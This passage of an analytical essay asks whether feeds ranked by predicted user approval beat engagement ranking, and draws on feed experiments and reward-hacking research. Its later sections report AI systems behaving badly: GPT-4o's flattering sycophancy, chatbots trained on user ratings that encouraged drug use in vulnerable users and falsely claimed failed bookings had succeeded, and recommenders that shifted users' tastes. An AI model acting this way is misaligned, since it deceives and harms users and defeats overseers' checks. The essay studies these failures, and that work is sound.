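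| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the hostility that the engagement feed added. Hostile tweets made up 11.6 per cent of the engagement feed, 9.3 per cent of the stated-preference feed and 8.5 per cent of the chronological feed. The stated-preference feed also made people happier than either real feed did. But it left them with a lower opinion of the other side than the chronological feed did, and on this measure it did not differ significantly from the engagement feed.

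People were bound to want far more of the tweets in the new feed, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to score the result. A live system would have to predict the answers. Suppose a person wants 13 of the 20 tweets. Ten chosen at random would include 6.5 wanted tweets on average, while ten chosen using the person's actual answers would all be wanted. A model that classified each tweet correctly 70 per cent of the time would mark about 11 as wanted, and the person would want about 9 of those. A feed of ten drawn from the 11 would therefore include about 8 wanted tweets. That is less than half the possible improvement over a random feed, and a real model might do worse.

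### Approving of hostility towards the other side

The stated-preference feed was less hostile mainly because it left out tweets attacking the reader's own side. Tweets hostile to the side the reader opposed made up 34 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement feed and 33 per cent in the stated-preference feed, so on average people were about as willing to keep such attacks as other political tweets.

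The stated-preference feed was also more one-sided, with a larger share of political tweets from the reader's own side than either the engagement or the chronological feed, and a smaller share from the other side. In the engagement feed, 50 per cent of political tweets came from the reader's own side and 16 per cent from the other side, compared with 48 and 11 per cent in the chronological feed. Many of the opposing tweets that engagement ranking added were presumably unwelcome, and ranking by stated preference removed them.

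Maria's cruel joke about the party she opposes would rank highly in such a feed. The audit therefore suggests that ranking by immediate survey answers instead of clicks would do little to reduce hostility that people enjoy or agree with.

This conflicts with an earlier result from Facebook. Agan and colleagues found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. They attributed the bias to quick, automatic reactions. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* suggests that political loyalty may be different because people endorse it on reflection. Many people would defend preferring posts from their own party, but few would defend preferring posts from their own race. If so, ranking by approval would correct for biases that people reject on reflection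 but preserve the ones they endorse, such as partisanship.

A feed based on people's stated values could have the same drawback. Epstein and colleagues found that X amplified posts at odds with many users' values, and they have built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by the values people say they hold. Epstein warns that the resulting feeds might do little more than echo personal tastes (Stanford University, 2026).

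### How many ties there were

Ranking by stated preferences can leave room for other aims. In the variant in the last column of the table, subtracting half a point from the scores of hostile tweets cut the share of political tweets that attacked the reader's opponents from 33 to 17 per cent, and people wanted the resulting feed just as much.

This is because the survey allowed only three answers. A hostile tweet with a "yes" scored 0.5 after the penalty, which still put it above every tweet with an "indifferent". The penalty therefore changed only the order of tweets with the same answer, and there were many of those. For example, a person who says "yes" to 13 of 20 tweets, "indifferent" to 4 and "no" to 3 gives an average score of about 0.5 per tweet. Their stated-preference feed is then a random ten of the 13 "yes" tweets. If three of the 13 are hostile, the variant can drop all three and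 still fill the feed with tweets the person wanted.

A survey with finer answers would have fewer ties. If people had rated tweets from 0 to 100, they might have rated some of the hostile ones very highly, and dropping those would have lowered the feed's score. The penalty didn't lower the score on the measure the researchers used, but that measure couldn't distinguish a tweet someone loved from one they merely didn't mind.

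The penalty also introduced a value that the participants hadn't expressed, since nobody asked them whether hostility should decide between two tweets they wanted equally. This seems a reasonable use of a designer's judgement because it never put an unwanted tweet above a wanted one. But the resulting improvement in political feeling came from the researchers' rule, so it can't count as an effect of approval.

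### Limits of the small pool

Half of the tweets available to the stated-preference feed came from the engagement feed. People might welcome civil arguments from the other side, but a pool of twenty tweets may not have contained any. With thousands of candidates, a feed ranked by approval could be less one-sided than the audit suggests. It could also be more one-sided, since a larger pool would contain enough tweets from a reader's own side to fill the whole feed.

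The participants weren't typical of Twitter users either. Among them, 53 per cent were aged 18 to 34 and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 33 per cent and 43 per cent of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. The main effects of engagement ranking held for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, so the political imbalance is probably a lesser problem than the short time span. The audit captured people's feeds at a few moments in February 2023, and nobody used the stated-preference feed long enough to get bored with it, follow different accounts or stop using Twitter.

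### Asking people whether they will return

Researchers at Meta have tested survey answers in a live ranking system, although they asked about intent to return rather than approval. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just seen a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

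Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The survey could follow any recommended video, including one the user had skipped, so the sample included the quick rejections that Kuaishou's panel misses. They also ran two other surveys under the same conditions with separate samples. One asked whether the video was worth the person's time, and the other asked how well it matched their interests.

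The researchers then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day, counting people as returning if they watched more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used the person's previous 28 days of activity, what they had done that day, how they had responded to the video, the video's topic, and their age group. They added one survey answer at a time to this model to see whether it improved the predictions.

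| Information used | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

TikTok's researchers evaluated their satisfaction model using AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the question about returning made a significant difference.

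A question about returning unsurprisingly predicts returning better than a question about whether a video was good, because someone who opens the app every morning will probably say they are likely to return whatever video they have just seen. The model accounts for past activity, but new and occasional users have little of it. The answer helped most for these users, with "very likely" raising their predicted probability of returning by 8.3 percentage points. Some of this effect may reflect their general opinion of the app rather than of the video. Like the generous ratings from Portuguese speakers in the earlier example, an answer that applies equally to every video can't help a platform rank them.

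The failure of "worth your time" is a more serious problem for the approval proposal, because this question is the closest of the three to approval. If posts that people approve of bring them back, their answers should help predict who returns, but they did not help once the model included data on people's behaviour. However, one answer about one video is a very weak test, since a person might see a hundred videos that day and whether they come back depends on all of them. Ranking every video by "worth your time" could still improve retention, even if a single answer is almost useless for predicting whether someone returns the next day.

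The wording also separates the two ideas. Maria could say that she is very likely to return for more cat videos while wishing that she wouldn't. She would be predicting her own behaviour, and a feed that maximised such answers would serve her habit. She could also be glad of the famine report but not expect to come back for more. Bakhshi and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 between the returning and "worth your time" questions and 0.58 between returning and interests. The exact figures are doubtful because they fall outside the confidence intervals printed beside them, 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70.

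### A small adjustment and a two-week test

To use the survey in ranking, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a given user would give a positive or a negative answer about a given video. They left out neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. They then added its prediction, p, to the existing ranking score as follows:

- If p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost, α.
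- If p is between 0.38 and 0.76, nothing changes.
- If p is below 0.38, the video loses β × (0.38 − p).

With a β of 1, a video with a p of 0.30 would lose 0.08 and one with a p of 0.10 would lose 0.28. The engineers set the upper threshold so that about four in five boosted videos would get a positive answer. The lower threshold was less strict, so only about three in five demoted videos would get a negative answer.

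The model had to predict people's answers mostly from their behaviour and facts about the video, although the paper also found that each kind of behaviour on its own was only weakly related to those answers. This is good evidence that the survey adds new information, but it also implies that the information is hard to predict for people who weren't asked. Since the model is imprecise, it is sensible to leave most videos untouched.

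In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year, with a plausible range from one every seven years to two a year. The like rate rose by 0.17 per cent and the skip rate fell by 0.19 per cent.

The effects on complaints were larger. Reported content fell by 1.4 per cent, negative feedback by 1.5 per cent and taps on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. The paper describes these figures as percentage changes in a table but as percentage points in a note below it. They are probably percentage changes, since sessions per user is a count and can't rise by a percentage point.

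The test shows that a platform can add survey predictions to its ranking without losing activity, at least for two weeks, and that people then complain slightly less. But Bakhshi and colleagues don't report whether users in the test group gave better survey answers, either to the question the model had learned from or to "worth your time". Kuaishou did report more satisfied answers in its test, while mostly maintaining performance on its existing objective. Both companies tested whether adding a survey term improves an engagement-based ranking, which is a much easier test to pass than whether surveys could replace that ranking.

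In the earlier example with three posts, adding predicted approval with a weight of 0.5 left the order unchanged, but larger weights changed it. A company that tested only the small weight might conclude that approval has no effect on what people see. The published tests have the same limitation, because they made small adjustments, which show what happens near the current ranking but provide little evidence about a feed in which approval counts for most of the score.

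### What practitioners have agreed on

Companies have run many more tests than they have published. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports on a workshop of 18 experts on content ranking across seven large platforms. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* summarises three points the experts agreed on. These are practitioners' claims, and the public evidence for them varies a good deal.

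Many platforms predict how users would answer surveys about individual items and use the predictions in ranking. Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou have all publicly described doing this, but platforms seldom disclose how much weight they give the predictions.

The experts also agreed that survey answers usually correlate with integrity metrics, which measure problems such as misinformation, abuse and spam. The public evidence is mixed. Reports fell in Meta's test, and the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit was less hostile than the engagement feed. But the audit also found that people were willing to keep attacks on their opponents, and users have often rated misinformation as informative in platforms' own surveys. Survey answers could still correlate with integrity metrics across all posts if people reliably rejected spam and misleading headlines, but that wouldn't justify using approval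 to detect the falsehoods and insults that people like.

The third claim, that ranking with survey answers can improve retention, has the weakest public support. Meta tested it directly, but sessions rose by only 0.030 per cent, the test lasted two weeks, and the survey asked about returning. Kuaishou's half a per cent rise was in viewing time, not retention. The experts may well have seen stronger results in longer internal tests, and "can improve" is a modest claim. But outsiders can't estimate how often retention improves, or how large the gain usually is, without seeing the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

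### When researchers choose what to demote

Outside researchers can re-rank a platform's feed without its permission. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, describes how to do it with a browser extension. The extension intercepts posts before they appear on the screen and can reorder them, rewrite their text, alter their like counts or insert new posts. It starts from the platform's own ranking, so users see a modified version of their normal feed.

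Piccardi and colleagues used this technique on X in a study published in *Science* in 2025. For ten days, their extension moved down posts that they considered likely to polarise people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 2.1 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", where people rate each party from 0 to 100. According to an earlier account of the work, which the Twitter audit cites, people didn't like or share fewer posts as a result.

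In that experiment, researchers decided which posts to demote, and users' wishes played no part in the ranking. This differs most clearly from ranking by approval when posts are hostile towards the other party. Piccardi's extension would move Maria's joke down whether or not she was glad to see it, while the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit would keep it because she was. Piccardi's result is good evidence that a feed's order can affect political hostility, at least for ten days, but it doesn't show that ranking by approval would have the same effect, and the audit gives some reason to doubt that it would.

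The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested the same technique on a larger scale. It is named after a competition in which researchers submitted ranking methods. A panel of judges helped choose three, and the organisers added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal rankings.

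| Method | What the extension did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
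| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, matched to the user's interests |

Across all five methods, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States over recent decades. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Only two methods had statistically significant effects individually. Add News had an effect of 0.044 standard deviations, and the method that both raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones had an effect of 0.042.

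Those effects are small, and the evidence for them isn't overwhelming. Stray and colleagues found significant changes in three of their ten main outcomes. Many people also dropped out. The first survey received 16,823 responses, but the last received only 3,739. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the people who stayed for six months may not resemble those who left. On the other hand, the extension didn't affect phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that changed the ranking everywhere might see larger effects.

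### The method closest to predicted approval

Diverse Approval is the only one of the five that predicted anything like approval. It used a language model to rate whether a post would be "valuable, interesting, and engaging" to both an average Republican and an average Democrat. This is a kind of bridging score based on predictions instead of votes. Because it predicts the approval of two imaginary average people, Maria would see a post they were both expected to value, even if her own answers suggested that she wouldn't.

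The estimated effect on hostility was in the right direction but wasn't statistically significant. With 1,433 people in the group, that is weak evidence against the method. This method was also the only one that appeared to reduce the time people spent on X, and the reduction was significant, while the other four appeared to increase it. Across all methods, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. The rise on X is a counterexample to the assumption that any change to a platform's ranking must reduce the time people spend there.

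A failure here would be only weak evidence against ranking by ordinary predicted approval, because the two ranking methods could produce very different feeds. Posts that appeal to both parties tend to leave out strong opinions that a particular reader might value highly. Ranking by each person's own approval would bring back those opinions, along with the one-sidedness that the Twitter audit found.

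### People's opinions of the improved feeds

Stray and colleagues also asked participants four questions about their experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks. On an index of the answers, people with altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences than the control group, by 0.038 standard deviations. The falls were largest for Challenging Stereotypes, at 0.064, and Add News, at 0.068, which also reduced hostility the most of the five altered feeds.

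If a platform had judged these methods by approval, it might well have rejected Add News. Whether that would be a mistake depends on how much a reader's opinion of their own feed should count relative to the benefit to everyone else of a less hostile public. The experiment at least shows that a reader's opinion and the public benefit can conflict in practice. The index doesn't measure approval directly, since someone can be glad of an unpleasant experience, as Maria is with the famine report. Asking people whether they were glad to see the inserted posts would have been a better test.

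The difference between methods also has a plausible explanation. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. The method that moved toxic posts down used only posts already in the feed, and showed no significant fall in experience. Northwestern University (2026) reports a similar result from a two-month test involving about 20 million posts. The researchers demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters, and raised posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue. People saw less toxic content, and weekly surveys suggested that they enjoyed the platform as much as before. Demoting posts may therefore reduce approval less than adding posts that researchers think people ought to see, though nobody has yet compared the two directly with approval as the outcome.

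### What each design can show about approval

The experiments differ in who judged the posts, whether anybody used the resulting feed, and how far the ranking moved from engagement.

| Experiment | What determined the order | Use of the new feed | What it can show about approval as the main objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter audit | Each person's actual answers | None | How a small pool changes when a ranker knows people's answers perfectly |
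| Bakhshi and colleagues | The existing score, adjusted by predicted answers about returning | 14 days | Whether a small survey term reduces activity |
| Kuaishou's questionnaire test | The existing system with a model of satisfaction added | 7 days | Whether a few answers can make later answers slightly better |
| Piccardi's experiment on X | Researchers' view of which posts polarise | 10 days | Whether re-ranking can affect hostility, whatever users want |
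| Stray and colleagues | Five sets of criteria chosen by researchers | Up to 6 months | Whether feeds that reduce hostility also please their users |

The Twitter audit comes closest to making approval the main objective, because only approval and chance affected the order of its third feed. It is also the furthest from a working system. The company tests used real predictions on real users, but gave approval, or something like it, a minor role. It is encouraging that a small survey term did no harm and that a rearranged list made people happier. Even together, though, these results don't show whether people would keep using a feed built mainly from predictions of their approval, or would be glad that they had.

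Outside researchers could test this with existing methods. Stray and colleagues put one survey question a week into participants' feeds. A new experiment could ask each person about five posts a week, which would yield up to 130 judgements per person in six months, or 182,000 from 1,400 people. That would be enough to check whether a model could rank two posts correctly for the same person, a check TikTok's researchers couldn't make.

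The experiment could then randomly assign people to a feed ranked by their own predicted approval, by predicted engagement, or by a combination of the two. The outcome would need to be something the model wasn't trained on, such as answers to a delayed survey that includes corrections. Otherwise the approval feed would have the same built-in advantage as the stated-preference feed in the Twitter audit. A fourth group could get the approval ranking with a small penalty for hostility, to test whether the penalty still doesn't lower approval when people can give finer answers than yes or no.

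## What goes wrong when a system optimises an approval model

A feed that ranks by predicted approval can go wrong even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. The approval model will overrate some posts, and a ranker that picks the highest predictions will tend to pick those. People may also approve of posts that mislead or harm them, in which case a more accurate model will find more such posts. And a system that plans ahead may be able to raise its score by changing what people approve of.

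### Picking the best-looking post

Suppose the posts available to a ranker have an average true approval of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model's prediction for each post is its true approval plus a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. True approval and error are both normally distributed, and the posts are independent of each other. The ranker scores 1,000 posts and shows the one with the highest prediction.

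Suppose a system ranks 1,000 posts by predicted approval. True approval is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and each prediction adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.141. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top post has a predicted approval of about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.141, or 0.96. Because true approval and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of the 0.46 by which this prediction exceeds the mean. The post's true approval is therefore only about 0.73.

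The approval model is unbiased across the pool, but it overestimates the top-ranked post, because a post reaches the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. The overestimate grows as the ranker has more posts to choose from.

| Posts to choose from | Predicted approval of the top post | Its true approval | True approval of the best post available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
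| 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Ranking by these predictions is still worthwhile because the true approval of the top post keeps rising. The overestimate is also smaller for a whole feed than for a single post. If a platform showed the top 35 of 3,000 posts, their average predicted approval would be 0.87 and their average true approval 0.68.

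A company could correct the overestimate by moving every prediction halfway back towards 0.5. If all the predictions are equally reliable, this leaves the order of the posts unchanged. The order is wrong when the model predicts some kinds of post less accurately than others. For example, half of the 1,000 posts might be cookery videos, with an error of 0.05, and half satire, with an error of 0.1. The cookery video with the highest predicted approval would score 0.84, and its true approval would be 0.77. The ranker would place the top piece of satire above it because its predicted approval would be 0.93, even though its true approval would be only 0.71.

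Selection therefore favours the kinds of post for which the model's predictions are least accurate. The company can correct this by moving unreliable predictions further towards the mean than reliable ones, which would put the cookery video back on top. To do that, it has to know how large the errors are for each kind of post, and it will know least about the kinds with few survey answers.

### When more choice makes the feed worse

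AI researchers have found that a larger pool can make the top post worse, though it never does in these examples. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens to a language model as it is optimised increasingly hard for a high score from a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer.

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. With both methods, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first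 and then fell.

For best-of-n, the true score R followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at a d of 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell.

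Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors independent of true quality can't produce this fall. They attribute it mostly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, for example, the model may give its highest scores to answers that are far too long.

A small change to the first example has the same effect. Suppose one post in 1,000 has a quirk that makes the model give it the highest possible score, although people approve of it no more than average. A pool of 10 posts rarely contains one, and the top post's true approval is still 0.61. This rises to 0.66 with 100 posts but falls to 0.58 with 1,000, because a pool of that size has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such post. With 10,000 posts it falls to 0.50, no better than choosing at random.

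*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows which errors cause a decline. If errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, more choice always helps. If large errors are somewhat more common than that, the benefit levels off. If they are much more common, the true value of the top item eventually returns to the average. It can fall below the average if the model makes its largest errors on bad items. For example, a feed would have this problem if approval of conspiracy videos were both low and unusually hard to predict.

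The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it is inevitable for results to improve and then decline under a broad class of selection methods. For feeds, "inevitable" is probably too strong, since the result depends on the approval model's errors. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, choosing from up to 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 pairings of model and task, and all six involved writing code. One model was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing from 32. Three others did worse than random selection even with only two answers to choose from.

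These results are fairly reassuring about small pools, but they are weak evidence about pools of thousands. When a system picks the top-rated post from 1,000, the result depends almost entirely on how accurate the model is in the top thousandth of its predictions. A company that spread 100,000 survey answers evenly over its pool would have only about 100 from that range, so it should survey more people about the posts the model rates highest.

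### Limiting the damage from prediction errors

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a problem much like the first example, in which a system picks among independent, normally distributed items using noisy comparisons. They show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40 per cent. Their experiments fitted this well, although log M without the square root fitted almost as well in some of them. The judgements came from a large language model, so human answers might behave differently.

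The formula also implies that a platform with little data should optimise less. It could show a random choice from the ten posts with the highest predictions instead of always showing the top one. With 1,000 posts and normal errors, this would lower true approval from 0.73 to 0.69. If one post in 1,000 has the quirk, however, it would raise true approval from 0.58 to about 0.67. The small loss in the first case seems worth accepting for a company that doesn't know what its model's largest errors are like.

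Gui and colleagues tested a similar remedy, capping the number of candidate answers when a separate set of checked answers showed problems among the highest-scoring ones. Compared with always choosing from 32 answers, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points overall. The method requires a reliable set of checked answers, and a cap that works for a pool of 32 may not be safe for a larger one.

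AI developers often limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping early. It did not raise the true score at a given distance. They also calculated, but did not test, that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds with fresh judgements would add βd log k to the true score, so going from one round to ten would help as much as going from ten to a hundred. This is another reason to keep collecting survey answers as the ranking changes, though fresh answers wouldn't remove the ordinary random errors in the first example.

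Changing the training method doesn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Kuaishou's adaptation of direct preference optimisation is a method of this kind. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse. Larger models help, but in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) even the best combination of model size and reward design had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9 per cent, where reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better.

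### When people approve of the wrong thing

All these remedies assume that people's approval is the right target and that the model merely predicts it badly. Maria's false story about the Christmas lights is a different problem, because she does approve of it. A model that predicted her approval more accurately would rank the story higher.

The same arithmetic shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 posts are convincing falsehoods, and readers who don't know they are false give them 0.15 more approval than other posts. With the original prediction errors, an average of about 1.8 of the ten top-ranked posts would be false. Perfect predictions would nearly double that number, to about 3.3.

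Gao and colleagues leave this problem out of their experiments by treating the judge's scores as the truth. They do mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp a ball but learned only to look as if it was grasping it. The people watching approved of what they saw, so a perfect model of their approval would have rewarded the trick.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took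 about a day.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

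Adding user ratings to a system's reward can make it more flattering, even if the ratings don't have much weight. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.6, while user ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.8. In a weighted average of the two, the flattering reply scores higher once the ratings have a weight of more than 0.25. Training then makes flattering replies more common, even though the main reward still scores the honest reply higher.

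OpenAI's account is good evidence that optimising for quick ratings can go wrong with real users, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the problem. The company changed several things at once, and its post-mortem describes no experiment that separates their effects.

OpenAI's failure to catch the problem is at least as relevant to feeds. It had run an A/B test, and users seemed to like the new model. But the test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve, so a good result was likely whether or not the replies were better. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

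A company that ranked posts by survey answers and judged the ranking by the same survey would have the same problem. Besides running a delayed survey with corrections, it could ask people who don't use the feed to read the posts it shows, since they might at least disagree with the model.

### Harm to a small share of users

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within days, partly because it was so widespread. Harm that affects only a few users would be harder to see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In some conversations, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use. In others, a user asked for a flight booking and the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the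 failure.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. In a further test with the therapist chatbot, only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the chatbot learned to give them that encouragement and still gave everyone else sensible advice.

In an invented example, encouragement raises approval by 0.4 among the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.4 among everyone else. Giving it to everyone lowers average approval by 0.384, but giving it only to the vulnerable users raises the average by 0.008. A system that can tell the two groups apart therefore scores higher by harming the smaller one, and a company that looks only at the average will see a slight improvement.

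These experiments show what such training can produce, not how often it happens. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and they concede that one of their scenarios was unrealistic. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues, from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the real people judging them. The GPT-4o episode later showed general sycophancy in a product with real users, but OpenAI's account gives no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users.

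Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, up to three quarters of the total. The chatbot's behaviour hardly improved, although it did better on standard safety tests. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but when the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable.

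A feed could target people in the same way, because it is designed to personalise what they see. At Kuaishou's response rate, a group of 2 per cent of users would supply up to about 2,000 answers for every billion views. That may well be enough for a model to learn that the group approves of, say, posts that encourage extreme dieting. To catch this, a company would have to check what the system shows to small groups, especially where a group approves of posts that doctors or most other users would reject. But the company has to know which groups to check, and the model may have picked out one that nobody has identified.

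### Changing what people approve of

This section has so far assumed that people's tastes stay the same while the system learns about them. A feed can also change those tastes, and a system that optimises over many sessions can score higher by doing so.

Suppose Maria approves of 70 per cent of explainers and 60 per cent of partisan commentary. Each session of commentary raises her approval of it by 5 percentage points, up to 90 per cent, while her approval of explainers stays the same. The table shows the sum of her approval rates over different numbers of sessions.

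| Sessions | Total if the feed shows explainers | Total if it shows commentary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 7.00 | 7.95 |

A ranker that scores one item at a time compares 0.70 with 0.60 and shows Maria an explainer. It ignores the approval that commentary would bring later. A system that maximises the ten-session total would show her commentary from the start, because the gains in seven sessions would outweigh the losses in two. This would change her tastes even if nobody had instructed the system to do so.

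In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say a system has an incentive to influence users if its actions can affect its reward by changing their state of mind. They add that a system may not act on this incentive because it lacks the data or the ability. Planning further ahead gives it more opportunities to do so, since no single recommendation can make someone addicted.

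*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated users whose tastes changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender that planned over a long period pushed nearly all users towards the same tastes. One that planned only one step ahead had a weaker version of the same effect. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

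The experiment shows that the incentive can matter, but its users behaved according to the researchers' model. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. The recommenders also maximised engagement rather than approval, though the same reasoning applies to approval if approval can change. Planning further ahead does not always make behaviour more harmful in experiments. Williams and colleagues tried training chatbots over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and the behaviour was no more harmful than with one or two.

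A ranker that scores one item at a time is less able to change people's tastes, but it can still do so by accident. If Maria happens to see some commentary and comes to like it, the next version of the model will predict higher approval for similar commentary, and the ranker will show her more of it. The company can also reintroduce long-term planning through its tests. If engineers try ten versions of a ranker and keep the one with the highest approval after a year, they may select the one that changes people's tastes most, even though each version scores only one item at a time.

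This complicates the obvious fix for hasty approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide than short-term feedback to whether flattery served someone well, but a system can also raise it more easily by changing the person's tastes. A company that adopts it should measure whether tastes have changed, as well as whether people are satisfied.

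### Which changes are acceptable

It is hard to say which changes in taste a system should avoid. Ten sessions of commentary are worth less than the explainers by Maria's original tastes (6.00 against 7.00), but more by the tastes she ends up with. Always using her original tastes would penalise a feed for helping her to enjoy statistics, while always using her latest ones would reward a feed for brainwashing her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should do when preferences can change, and concludes that all of them may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

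Carroll and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that designers specify some changes they consider safe and penalise departures from them. The simplest version treats only Maria's original tastes as safe. The penalty is then how much more the commentary is worth by her new tastes than by her old ones, which is 7.95 − 6.00, or 1.95. Explainers incur no penalty. A system that subtracts a weighted penalty will choose explainers if the weight is above 0.95 / 1.95, or about 0.49.

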